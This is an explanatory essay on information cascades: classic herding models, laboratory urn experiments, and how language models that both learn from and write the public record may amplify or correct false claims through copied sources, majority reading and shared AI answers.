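# Information cascades when language models both learn from and write the public record

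## How an information cascade forms and why it can be wrong

In an information cascade, each newcomer makes the same choice regardless of their own evidence. People can get there by reasoning sensibly. A patient waiting for a transplant who learns that others in the queue turned a kidney down has some reason to think the kidney is bad, and may refuse it too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) lists refusals of good kidneys among the field evidence that people learn this way. If later patients refuse because earlier ones did, a long run of refusals contains hardly more evidence about the kidney than the first two or three, though it appears to contain much more.

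Economists developed the theory of information cascades in the early 1990s to describe people who watch other people. Language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, now draw on the public record (the web pages, papers, reference works and news that people and models can read) and write a growing part of it. A model's confident error can therefore end up on a page that another model or person can later mistake for evidence. The question is when this loop amplifies wrong claims, when they die out, and what corrects them.

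A language model takes in the public record through training and retrieval. In training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the text of a corpus, a very large collection of documents, well. Claims that recur in the corpus affect those numbers, but the model does not keep the documents as separate items with their sources attached, and the corpus includes nothing written after the collection date. In retrieval, software searches the web or a database when someone asks a question and adds what it finds to the model's input, which the model uses to answer. A page published this morning can shape an answer this afternoon through retrieval, but it can change the model itself only through a later round of training. The theory of information cascades is exact for people in a queue who watch those ahead of them, and neither training nor retrieval is quite the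 same as that.

### Two equal choices are enough

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In the model, a claim is either true or false, with even odds at the outset. People decide one after another, in a fixed order, whether to endorse or reject it. Each person has one private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees. The signal points to the truth with probability q, called its precision, which is above one half. The signals are independent of each other, given the truth. Each person sees what their predecessors chose but not why. Everyone wants only to be right, and there is no reward for agreeing or penalty for dissenting.

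Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here, each signal in favour of the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by q/(1−q), and each signal against divides them by the same factor. With q = 0.7, the factor is 7/3. A signal for and a signal against cancel, so only the difference between the number of signals for and against matters.

Ann decides first. She has nothing but her own signal and follows it, which means that everyone after her can read her signal off her choice. Suppose she endorses the claim. If Bob's signal also favours it, he endorses too. If his signal is against, it cancels Ann's and leaves him at even odds, and what he does with that tie turns out to matter a good deal. Assume for now that he goes with his own signal. Two endorsements then reveal two favourable signals, and the public belief, the probability that an onlooker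 with no signal would give to the claim, is

q² / (q² + (1−q)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845.

Carol starts from a public belief of 0.845 in favour of the claim. If her signal is against it, she divides the odds by 7/3 and arrives at 0.70 in favour, so she still endorses the claim. She also endorses it if her signal is favourable. Dan knows that her choice doesn't depend on her signal, so he learns nothing from it. He therefore starts from the same public belief of 0.845 and endorses the claim whatever his own signal, as does everyone after him.

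Had Ann and Bob disagreed, their signals would have cancelled and Carol would have stood where Ann stood. A pair disagrees with probability 2q(1−q) = 0.42, so after ten people only about 1.3 percent of queues have still not tipped. The cascade is a wrong cascade, one that settles on the false answer, whenever the first pair to agree both held misleading signals:

(1−q)² / (q² + (1−q)²) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 0.155.

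In the 1992 paper, Bob tosses a coin when he is tied. His endorsement is then weaker evidence, because he may have held a contrary signal and followed Ann only because of the coin toss. Carol still follows, though she has less evidence for doing so. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both conventions. If a tied person follows their own signal with probability b, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is (1−q)(1−bq) / (1−2bq(1−q)). This is 0.155 when b is 1 and 0.247 when b is one half, as in Bob's coin toss.

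| With q = 0.7 | Tied people follow their own signal | Tied people toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Public belief after two equal choices | 0.845 | 0.753 |
| Carol's belief when her own signal disagrees | 0.700 | 0.567 |
| Chance of no cascade after two people | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Chance that the cascade is wrong | 0.155 | 0.247 |

Someone deciding alone at this precision is wrong 30 percent of the time, so the queue does help, but very little compared with people sharing their signals. The majority of 101 signals would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues measures the share of the possible gain over deciding alone that a queue achieves when people see only choices. Under the coin rule, this share never reaches half, and at q = 0.7 it is about 18 percent. The outcome also depends on the order of the signals rather than the balance of the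 evidence. Two favourable signals followed by any number of contrary ones produce an endorsement cascade, while the same signals in the opposite order produce a rejection.

Giving the first person in the queue better evidence can make the queue as a whole less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's precision is 0.71 and that everyone else's is 0.70. Bob no longer faces a tie when his signal contradicts Ann's choice. He follows her whatever his own signal is, so the cascade starts with him. Everyone's choice now depends on Ann's signal alone and is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 or 84 percent when Ann was no better than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 1992 about noisy public announcements that come before anyone has chosen, and suggested that sketchy early reports on the benefits of oat bran may have done more harm than good. Institutions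 sometimes guard against this problem. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, so that the juniors committed themselves before hearing the most respected opinion.

### The cost that followers impose on others

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same result. In his example, a hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and general opinion favours A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them hold a private signal that B is better, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's signal for B cancels the first person's signal for A, so the second person follows general opinion and also picks A. Everyone who arrives later has the same reason to pick A, so all hundred eat there even though their pooled evidence favours B.

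Banerjee locates the fault in the second customer, who does nothing unreasonable. By joining, that customer withholds a signal that would have sent the third to B and everyone else after. He calls this a herd externality, a cost that falls on people further back and that the person deciding has no reason to count. (Herding, in the sense it will have from here on, is the wider term: following the choices of others, whether or not one's own evidence has become irrelevant.)

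His formal model has a continuous range of options, of which exactly one pays. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and the signal names the right option with probability β and is otherwise pure noise. People without a signal copy somebody. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, in a population of any size, comes to

(1−α)(1−β) / (1−α(1−β)).

If half the people have a signal and half the signals are right, there is a one-in-three chance that no one chooses the right answer. In a large crowd, someone would almost certainly choose it if the same people couldn't see each other's choices.

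In Banerjee's model, the remedy is to have the first n people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Two independent wrong guesses on a continuous range practically never coincide, so if two of the n agree, they must both be right, and everyone later can safely follow them. Banerjee adds that this makes people better off only on average, before they know their place in the queue. He also considers paying a premium to whoever finds the right option first, as academia and patent law do. The premium delays herding, but unless it is very large, enough people eventually choose one option that even an informed person gives up the chance of the premium and joins them.

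### What the result depends on

The damage begins when Carol's choice stops showing her evidence, because she can only endorse or reject. An endorsement at a probability of 0.70 looks the same as one at 0.93, which she would have reached with a favourable signal. If people announced their probabilities instead, others could work out each person's signal, and public belief would keep improving. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Lee proved in 1993 that wrong cascades always remain possible when the available actions are discrete. They disappear when choices respond at least slightly to every change in evidence. Banerjee compares his own model with a case in which people take turns stating their best guess of an unknown average and are penalised by the square of their error. In that case, the guesses converge on the truth. In his model, people herd even though their options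 are continuous, because a near miss gets no reward and so nobody shifts their choice towards their own signal.

Giving people more options can make their answers less accurate. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, and each person in a queue picks one of those numbers to minimize their expected squared error. At q = 0.7, the first person follows their signal, and under the own-signal rule the queue ends with an average squared error of 0.155. If people can also answer one half, the first person does so whatever their signal, because that answer has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the signal. Their answer then reveals nothing about their signal, which leaves the next person in the same position. Everyone answers one half, so none of the evidence in the queue is shared and the error stays at 0.25.

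Whether a wrong cascade can form also depends on how strong the signals can be. At q = 0.7, no single signal can move the odds by more than a factor of 7/3, so once the public odds pass 7/3, nobody's evidence can outweigh them. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) recounts work from 2000 in which Smith and Sørensen distinguished bounded signals like these from unbounded ones, where there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to go against any crowd. With unbounded signals, public belief converges to the truth. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) gives the example of normally distributed signals, which are occasionally extreme enough that wrong cascades do not form. For a factual claim such as a date of birth, the difference is between a population where everyone has only a hunch and one where someone occasionally has the birth certificate.

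When signals are bounded but vary continuously, public belief approaches the threshold beyond which private evidence would stop mattering but never crosses it, so strictly speaking no information cascade occurs. Choices still settle on one option, sometimes the wrong one, which means the distinction matters little to anyone relying on the outcome.

All of this assumes that people know how good each other's signals are. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen, 2026) drops that assumption. In Chen's model, people are unsure what kind of evidence others had, and they judge each option by the worst case they consider possible. With enough of this uncertainty, cascades arise almost surely, whatever the signals are like. Even a minimal amount can start a cascade when signals are bounded, and can lead a crowd to settle on a wrong answer when they are unbounded. These results might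 not hold for people who focus less on the worst case. Still, they make the birth-certificate case much less reassuring, because people who read a claim on a web page rarely know how good the writer's evidence was.

### Why a cascade is fragile

A cascade in the 1992 model does not grow stronger as more people join, unlike conformity that comes from punishment or from a liking for company. Ten thousand endorsements rest on the same two early choices as three endorsements do, and everyone who reasons correctly knows this. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore made fragility central to their paper, which aimed to explain both why people across a whole society copy each other and why they drop a shared habit so abruptly.

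The table shows how little evidence can break a cascade. Cascades are more often wrong when tied people toss coins, but they are also easier to break. In that case, Carol endorses against her own signal with a confidence of only 0.567, so one contrary public signal with a precision just above 0.567, weaker than any private signal, is enough to make her follow her own signal again. When tied people follow their own signals, she is more confident, and the public signal has to be as precise as a private one.

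A broken cascade can form again on the same answer. If one contrary signal is published during a wrong cascade, with q = 0.7 for all signals and the own-signal rule in place, the next few people act on their own evidence until a new cascade forms. The new cascade is correct with probability 0.59. If a misleading signal of the same strength interrupts a correct cascade, the new cascade is wrong only about 5 percent of the time, because the private evidence people then act on mostly points to the truth. An occasional shock therefore does much more good than harm, even when it is unreliable.

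Repeated shocks make a correct cascade even more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that the thousandth person in a queue is in a correct cascade when q = 0.75. It is 0.81 with no public signals, 0.86 with an average of one per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten. If independent public signals keep coming, people in the queue eventually settle on the right answer.

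It is easy to overlook the independence in that last condition and the assumption that people discount the choices of those who only follow others. Someone who treats each repetition of a claim as new evidence, a habit called naive counting, would find a cascade more convincing with every copy, and one contrary signal would not sway them.

### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with an urn game. The experimenters picked one of two urns without showing which. Participants each saw one draw from it privately, then took turns announcing a guess, and were paid if they guessed correctly. In the version that others have reanalysed most, six people guessed in sequence and each draw had a two in three chance of pointing to the correct urn. At that accuracy, the theory predicts that 20 percent of cascades will be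 wrong if people follow their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the opening guesses made it rational to follow others.

Goeree and colleagues found that participants whose draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, though in theory they never should. Nearly 5 percent went against the cascade even though their own draw supported it, which is hard to explain except as a mistake.

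Much of the failure to follow others comes from people trusting their own signal more than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and compared each decision with the one that would have earned the most, given how people actually played. A rational participant abandons their own signal once it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against it were worse than two to one. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, revisited the question using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, mostly from the same data. They objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the experimenters had set it and told everyone what it was. Using the true values reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. People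 abandoned their signal when the chance that it was wrong reached 0.61, compared with 0.68 in Weizsäcker's analysis and 0.50 under perfect reasoning. When following others was the better choice, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in the earlier analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 percent of the time.

This bias hurts the person who has it but helps the people behind. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, participants in Bob's position who faced a tie followed their own signal about 85 percent of the time. Putting b = 0.85 into the formula at q = 0.7 gives a wrong cascade in 19 percent of queues, compared with 25 percent if people broke ties by tossing a coin. Following one's own signal later in the queue helps more, because it reveals private evidence after the theory says choices should have stopped revealing any.

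Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with sequences of 20 and 40 people at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles. Each urn held nine balls, and a draw pointed to the correct urn with probability 5/9 or 6/9. The theory predicts that practically every sequence will settle into one lasting cascade, but this happened in 17 of 206 sequences with 20 people and 8 of 116 with 40. In the rest, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, three or more times per sequence on average. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 percent held a signal that contradicted it, so the collapses carried information. The next cascade was wrong in under 6 percent of cases after a correct cascade broke, and correct in over 21 percent after a wrong one broke.

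Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make errors, but make them less often when they expect to lose more by them. Someone whose own signal disagrees with a cascade expects to lose less by going against it, and so is more likely to do so. A defection therefore always reveals something about that person's signal, and in the long run beliefs converge on the truth. This may take a very long time. The same 21 percent means that nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong answer.

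Cascades also seem much more likely to last when people's private evidence is better. Unbroken cascades occurred in 5 of 172 sequences at a precision of 5/9, in 20 of 150 at 6/9, and in 28 of 30 at 3/4, although the last figure comes from a single extra session with 20 people per sequence. Better-informed people fall into wrong cascades less often. The own-signal formula gives 10 percent at a precision of 3/4 and 39 percent at 5/9. But once they are in a wrong cascade, they have less reason to doubt the people ahead of them and seem to stay in it, so the error is less likely to be corrected.

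## What cascade theory predicts when models read and write the same record

Each person in the queue has a private signal, reads the history of earlier choices, and adds a choice to that history for the next person to read. Each of these elements has a counterpart when models read the public record and add to it, but the counterparts differ between retrieval and training.

| In the queue | A model answers from retrieved pages | Developers train a new model |
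|---|---|---|
| Private signal | Evidence not yet in the record, such as a document the user supplies or a calculation the model runs | First-hand reporting and research that people have added since the last round |
| Choice | The claim as it stands in the published answer | The claim as it stands in everything the new model goes on to write |
| History | The few pages that the search returns | The whole corpus |
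| Next person | Whoever searches next, human or model | The next model to go through training |

Everyone in the 1992 queue has a private signal, but a model that writes a page from other pages often has none. Bara (2026) points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it from memory of its training. But that memory comes from an earlier state of the same record, and every running copy of the model shares it, so it is closer to old history than to a private signal. Language models that write without new evidence resemble the people in Banerjee's model who receive no signal and copy somebody. When the share of people with a signal falls from half to one in ten, the chance that nobody ever finds the right option rises from one in three to 47 percent.

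### Where the fit is poor

Carol could only endorse or reject, whereas a writer can also explain how sure they are and what their evidence was. Among rational readers, this should prevent most wrong cascades, but only if writers include their doubts and later writers keep them. If a claim is first credited to one local newspaper and then stated as plain fact two pages later, readers of the later page learn no more about the evidence than they would from Carol's yes or no.

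People in the queue also know who went before whom, but someone reading web pages often can't tell which was written first, let alone which other pages each writer had read.

Cascade theory fits training less well than retrieval. Training takes in millions of documents at once, so there is a sequence only from one round to the next. It also rewards a model for predicting text, which is different from being right about the world. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes this part of the loop with averages instead of choices. In its model, each person gets one signal at the start and then repeatedly averages their belief with their neighbours' beliefs and the output of an AI. That output is itself a mix of the AI's previous output and people's current beliefs, which the AI has already influenced. Everyone ends up agreeing, and the paper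 examines how far their shared belief is from the average of the original signals. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data bring people closer to that average across the whole range of social networks considered, but essentially none do if it updates too fast.

That model adds no new evidence after the start, so it gives a pessimistic picture of a world where reporters and scientists keep finding more. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) includes verification, which reduces errors as they spread from person to person and back into training. The outcome depends on whether the spread or the verification has the stronger effect.

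### Three ways of reading a record

What happens to a false claim depends largely on how readers treat repetition. They might work out which texts are copies, count every text as independent evidence, or repeat claims in proportion to how common they are.

A **Bayesian reader** asks whether each page adds new evidence or repeats evidence from other pages. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a queue in which everyone sees the same AI verdict. Bayesian users count the verdict once, so it changes the belief the queue starts from and adds nothing afterwards. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe how demanding this reasoning is, because earlier imitation makes a group's behaviour so redundant that a rational observer should imitate rather little, and sometimes do the opposite of what others did.

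On the web, the reader also has to guess who copied whom, and Bara proves that the texts alone can't show this. Suppose two pages agree on a claim and each has a 0.7 chance of being right. The claim's probability is 0.845 if the pages are independent and 0.70 if one copies the other. Since the pages look the same either way, any single answer is off by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. The best a reader can do is weight the two cases by how likely each is. If copying had a 50% chance before the reader saw that the pages agree, the answer is 0.753.

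Similar wording is a poor guide to copying. When Bara tested a program that groups reports by similarity, changing the wording shifted the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real sources shifted it by 0.04. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, built a detector that traced 92 percent of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. Copying was common before such rewrites were easy to produce. In 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, the detector matched 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet.

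A second report from the same source can still be worth something, if its writer noticed what the first one missed. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate the value exactly for a simple case in which each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if the reports are pure copies. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, Bara derives the rule that m reports are worth

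m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When he had one small language model read the same memo repeatedly, its misreadings were correlated too. His estimates put ρ at about 0.81, so even an unlimited number of readings would be worth only about 1.2 independent reports.

A **naive counter** takes every text at face value. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied such people in a queue where rational people would always reach the truth. Everyone announces an exact probability, and now and then someone has a signal strong enough to outweigh any crowd. The only flaw is that each person treats earlier announcements as if they reflected nothing but the announcer's own signal. The third person then counts the first signal twice, once directly and once as part of the second person's announcement. The fourth counts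 it four times, and the tenth 256 times. In terms of the logarithm of the odds, which lets evidence add up, person t arrives at

own signal + Σ 2^(t−1−s) × (signal of person s), summed over everyone earlier.

When readers are naive, the first signal gets half of the total weight. In simulations of one version, about 11 percent of queues became certain of the wrong answer. By contrast, Bayesian readers who start from even odds become 99 percent sure of a falsehood at most once in 99 times. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found and repaired a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty.

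Naive readers can do worse than people who see nobody else's opinion. If the penalty is the fourth power of the error, a reader who is always certain but wrong 11 percent of the time has an average penalty of 0.11, while one who always answers one half has a penalty of 0.06. Seeing others' opinions never makes rational readers do worse on average.

Eyster and Rabin report that naive herding also occurs when people can't see the order of earlier moves and when several people move at once, which are two of the ways the public record differs from a queue. The herding disappears when each person sees only the previous person's move. A chain of summaries, each made only from the last, therefore counts every signal once. Double counting begins when a reader sees a summary alongside the article it came from, as tends to happen in a web search.

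*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines a broader failing. People with persuasion bias make no allowance for repetition of any kind, so a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. Suppose twenty articles openly credit the same press release. The naive people in Eyster and Rabin's model know that everyone has seen the release and don't count it twenty times, but people with persuasion bias do. In an experiment reported in *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), people had more influence if many others listened to them, and also if they listened to many others. Both conditions apply to a popular model with a search tool, since many people consult it and it reads many sources.

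A **sampler** repeats each claim in proportion to its share of the record, without weighing the claims. Training pushes a model towards this behaviour, because a model that imitates its corpus faithfully will produce a claim found in 20 percent of the relevant pages in about 20 percent of its answers. The share stays the same on average but changes randomly from round to round, which is called sampling drift. Peterson (2024) recounts in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that finite samples tend to lose rare items, which is one cause of model collapse. A claim on one page in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next hundred pages, and once it is gone it can return only from a fresh source.

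### Which kind of reader a model is

Today's best models can weigh reports much as a Bayesian would when told how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 puzzles, each with two sources, three reports per source and a full description of how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three pure copies as about 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting odds. Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because they ignored good evidence.

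Web pages don't come with such descriptions. Metales and colleagues showed older models news reports about invented people, so the models had no other information about them. Replacing one report with three identical reprints from different outlets raised the share of false claims accepted from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4. Sampling can't explain the increase, because every report about the person carried the claim in both cases. Counting copies doesn't fully explain the results either, since ten copies persuaded both models less often than three did. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent, so the models seem to have used outlet names as a rough sign of independence.

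Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant response to identical reprints, and it accepted none of the claims when given a note that all the reports came from one wire story. Without a note, it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A model can therefore discount copies that are identical or labeled as copies and still mistake a rewritten copy for a second source.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that most models were sensitive to some forms of dependence. They add that a model adopts an outside error more readily when it already finds the error plausible. This raises the risk that a model will readopt its own earlier mistakes from the record, since it is likely to find them plausible.

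Some developers try to add the missing check for whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for grading a search agent's sources this way. The grader has to trace each source to its "evidence root", where its support ultimately comes from, and count reposts, mere paraphrases and articles based on the same press release as one source.

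### Five copies against two reports

Suppose that five pages repeat a false claim from a single source, while two reporters have independently found that the claim is wrong. Each of the three sources had a 0.7 chance of being right, and the claim was initially as likely to be true as false. A reader who treats every report as independent counts five for the claim and two against. The difference of three gives odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, and a probability of 0.93 that the claim is true. A reader who knows about the copying counts one report for and two against, which gives odds of 3 to 7 and a probability of 0.30. A sixth copy would raise the first reader's probability to 0.97 and leave the second's unchanged.

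A reader can reach the right conclusion without knowing that the five pages are copies, as long as they don't rule out copying, as the naive counter does. Suppose the pages are either all copies of one source or all independent. Five independent reports would all support even a true claim only 17 percent of the time, whereas five copies always agree, so the agreement is evidence of copying. A reader who starts by giving copying a 50 percent chance ends up giving the claim a probability of 0.35. Any starting suspicion above about 14 percent is enough for the reader to conclude, correctly, that the claim is more likely false than true.

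### The majority of five pages

The second example follows a claim over time. A reader draws five pages at random from the record and repeats whatever most of them say. If a share x of all pages carries the false claim, the reader repeats it with probability

10x³(1−x)² + 5x⁴(1−x) + x⁵.

A false claim on 20 percent of pages comes out 6 percent of the time, and one on 60 percent of pages comes out 68 percent of the time. If the next readers draw on the pages that these readers wrote, the gap widens with every round. (The table assumes a very large record.)

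| Share of pages with the false claim | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority readers, false claim rare | 20% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Majority readers, false claim common | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| Samplers, on average | 20% or 60% | no change | no change | no change |

Following the majority strengthens whichever claim is ahead, whether it is true or false. Well-covered subjects should mostly be safe, because the truth is usually ahead. Subjects with few pages, such as a minor official or a new product, are at more risk because chance can put a falsehood ahead at the start. Even if the first five pages are independent and each is right with probability 0.7, there is a 16 percent chance that most of them are wrong. A model also follows the majority among the pages its search returns, where the share of true pages may be quite different from the share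 on the web as a whole.

New evidence can overturn a false majority if enough of it arrives. Suppose that in each round some pages come from people who check the claim for themselves and are right 70 percent of the time, while everyone else follows the majority of five. If one page in ten comes from a checker, a false claim that starts at 60 percent still rises and settles at about 93 percent. If three in ten do, it falls to about 10 percent. The tipping point is a little over a quarter, and above it the false claim loses its majority from any starting share. If everyone else is a sampler instead, there is no tipping point, and any share of checkers, however small, moves the false share steadily towards 30 percent, the checkers' own error rate. The exact figures are specific to this simplified setup, but the contrast between a sudden collapse and a steady shift does not depend on them.

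### Six predictions

If readers of the record behave like people in a cascade, six things should follow.

1. **Early accidents decide the outcome.** Repeated runs with the same evidence available should end differently, depending on which pages happened to come first.
2. **Confidence rises without accuracy.** Bara had a model write up to 32 reports on a single memo for each of 300 fictional companies, then pooled them as if they were independent. Intervals meant to contain the truth 95 percent of the time did so 94 percent of the time with one report and 26 percent with 32.
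3. **The rate of wrong outcomes does not vanish as the record grows.** Later pages mostly repeat the first few, so adding more of them does little to correct a bad start.
4. **Independent evidence prevents wrong outcomes or reverses them.** When each of Bara's reports came from a separate memo, with 16 memos in all, pooling them as independent worked as well as a method that tracked the sources.
5. **Bare answers are worse than answers with reasons and doubt.** For Bayesian readers, an exact probability may be enough. Naive counters also need to know where the evidence came from, since the people in Eyster and Rabin's queue announce exact probabilities and still go wrong.
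6. **Naive counters are harder to correct than Bayesians.** If the source behind the five copies retracts its claim, a Bayesian discards all five pages and the probability falls to 0.155. A naive counter crosses off one page and stays at 0.845.

Perfect Bayesians who decide in sequence also make lasting errors that depend on early accidents. Agents grow more confident with every copy, and so resist correction, only if they naively count each copy as independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) similarly predicts that the feedback loop between people and language models will settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence hardly shifts.

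### How to tell a cascade from sampling drift

Samplers would also produce different outcomes in repeated runs and benefit from independent evidence, so neither observation is good evidence of a cascade. A loss of variety isn't good evidence either. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out, which fits a loop that entrenches beliefs, but drift also removes variety.

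The size of the record distinguishes drift from a cascade more clearly. Under pure drift, the chance that a claim eventually takes over the record equals its starting share, so a false claim on 20 percent of pages takes over one time in five, however large the record is. But drift is much slower in a larger record. With 100 new pages per round, a share of 20 percent typically moves by about 4 percentage points in a round, and with 10,000 pages it moves by 0.4. Over a fixed number of rounds, drift should therefore produce fewer wrong takeovers as the record grows, while the rate should hardly change for a cascade that starts from a handful of pages.

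Drift does not predict that writers will sound more certain, or that stating reasons and doubts will improve the outcome. It can look like rising confidence, however, if researchers measure confidence by how often a model gives the same answer when they repeat a question, because that agreement rises whenever variety falls. The certainty expressed in the text is a better measure.

The most direct test is to put a false claim on a known share of pages, ask a model about it many times with fresh draws from those pages, and compare the share of false answers with the share of false pages. For a sampler, the two shares are equal. For a majority reader, the share of false answers is lower than the share of false pages when fewer than half the pages are false, and higher when more than half are. If 60 percent of pages are false, a sampler gives the false answer 60 percent of the time and a majority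 reader of five pages gives it 68 percent of the time. A few hundred answers would be enough to tell them apart. With 15 pages per draw, the majority reader gives the false answer 79 percent of the time. Replacing copied pages with independent reports, while keeping the shares the same, would then identify a Bayesian, because only a Bayesian's answers should change.

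## What happens when many people rely on one model

Everyone in the original queue has a private signal independent of everyone else's. If Ann and Bob ask the same chatbot instead, their choices may rest on a single answer, and Carol, who sees only the choices, can't tell whether they do.

### One AI signal that only its users see

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared AI to the 1992 queue. Each person uses the AI with probability λ. All AI users see the same signal, a single draw with precision qA, and have no other private evidence. Everyone else has an independent signal of precision qI. People see what their predecessors chose, but not which of them used the AI.

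Sharing a signal has two opposite effects. People who see the same signal tend to choose alike, so runs of identical choices become more common, which Wang calls the echo-herding effect. Careful observers know this and treat a run as weaker evidence than they otherwise would, which Wang calls the echo-discount effect.

Suppose half the people use the same AI, which is right 60 percent of the time, and the rest have independent signals that are right 70 percent of the time. Ann goes first and endorses a claim. Bob goes second and uses the AI, whose signal is against the claim. He can infer that Ann didn't use the AI, because she would have rejected the claim if she had. Her signal is more reliable than the AI's, so he endorses the claim too. He would also have endorsed it if the AI's signal had been in favour. Because AI users in Bob's position always copy Ann, the first two people agree 78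 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in a queue without AI where the second person follows their own signal.

Carol knows that Bob may have been an AI user who would have copied Ann regardless, so two endorsements bring the public belief to only 0.708, instead of 0.845. That is still just enough to outweigh a contrary signal of her own, so a cascade starts on weaker evidence. The first two people lead everyone to the wrong answer in 23 percent of these queues, compared with 9 percent of queues without AI.

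Whenever the AI is less precise than people's own signals, its users start following the crowd before independent people do, and the AI's signal never becomes public knowledge. The effect on wrong cascades depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. If they follow their own signals, any amount of AI use makes a wrong cascade more likely. If they toss a coin, heavy use (more than half the queue) makes it more likely, but light use makes it less likely. For example, with one AI user in ten, Ann's choice has a precision of 0.69. Bob's own signal, at 0.70, is slightly better evidence, so he follows it instead of tossing a coin. In the earlier case, Ann's precision was 0.71 and everyone copied her.

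If the AI's signal is more precise than people's own, it eventually becomes public, though sometimes very late. With one AI user in ten and an AI precision of 0.8, Ann's choice has a precision of 0.71, and independent people copy her from the start. An AI user whose signal disagrees with Ann's choice goes against her, however many people have copied her. Nobody else would, so that choice reveals the AI's signal to everyone. If the AI's signal matches Ann's choice, nobody breaks the run, and the longer it lasts, the surer people can be of the match.

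After someone breaks the run, the public evidence consists of the AI's signal on one side and Ann's on the other. For everyone to follow the AI from then on, its signal has to outweigh Ann's as well as any contrary signal the next person holds. In other words, it has to be worth more than two ordinary signals, which at qI = 0.7 means a precision above

qI² / (qI² + (1−qI)²) = 0.845.

Above this threshold the queue always settles on the AI's answer, so it is wrong exactly as often as the AI. The share of AI users affects only how soon this happens, and the signals of independent people don't change the outcome, however many of them there are. At the threshold the AI is wrong 15.5 percent of the time, which is also the ordinary wrong-cascade rate. The rates match because an ordinary cascade is based on two agreeing signals, and the AI's answer at the threshold is exactly as strong as two agreeing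 signals.

When the AI's precision is between 0.7 and 0.845, its signal does not decide the outcome by itself, and independent people keep using their own signals for a while. In this range, a more precise AI can make the queue less accurate. With qI = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the wrong-cascade rate jumps by 0.029 as the AI's precision passes 0.734, and by 0.038 as it passes 0.845.

| Precision of the AI | Error rate of the AI alone | Wrong-cascade rate |
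|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.170 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.187 |
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.120 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The jumps occur because a more convincing AI starts a cascade after fewer choices, so less other evidence is used. Once someone has gone against Ann and revealed the AI's signal, starting a cascade takes two more choices on the AI's side just below 0.734, one just above it, and none at 0.845. For the queue to become as accurate as it was before each jump, the AI has to improve by 0.047 after the first and 0.038 after the second.

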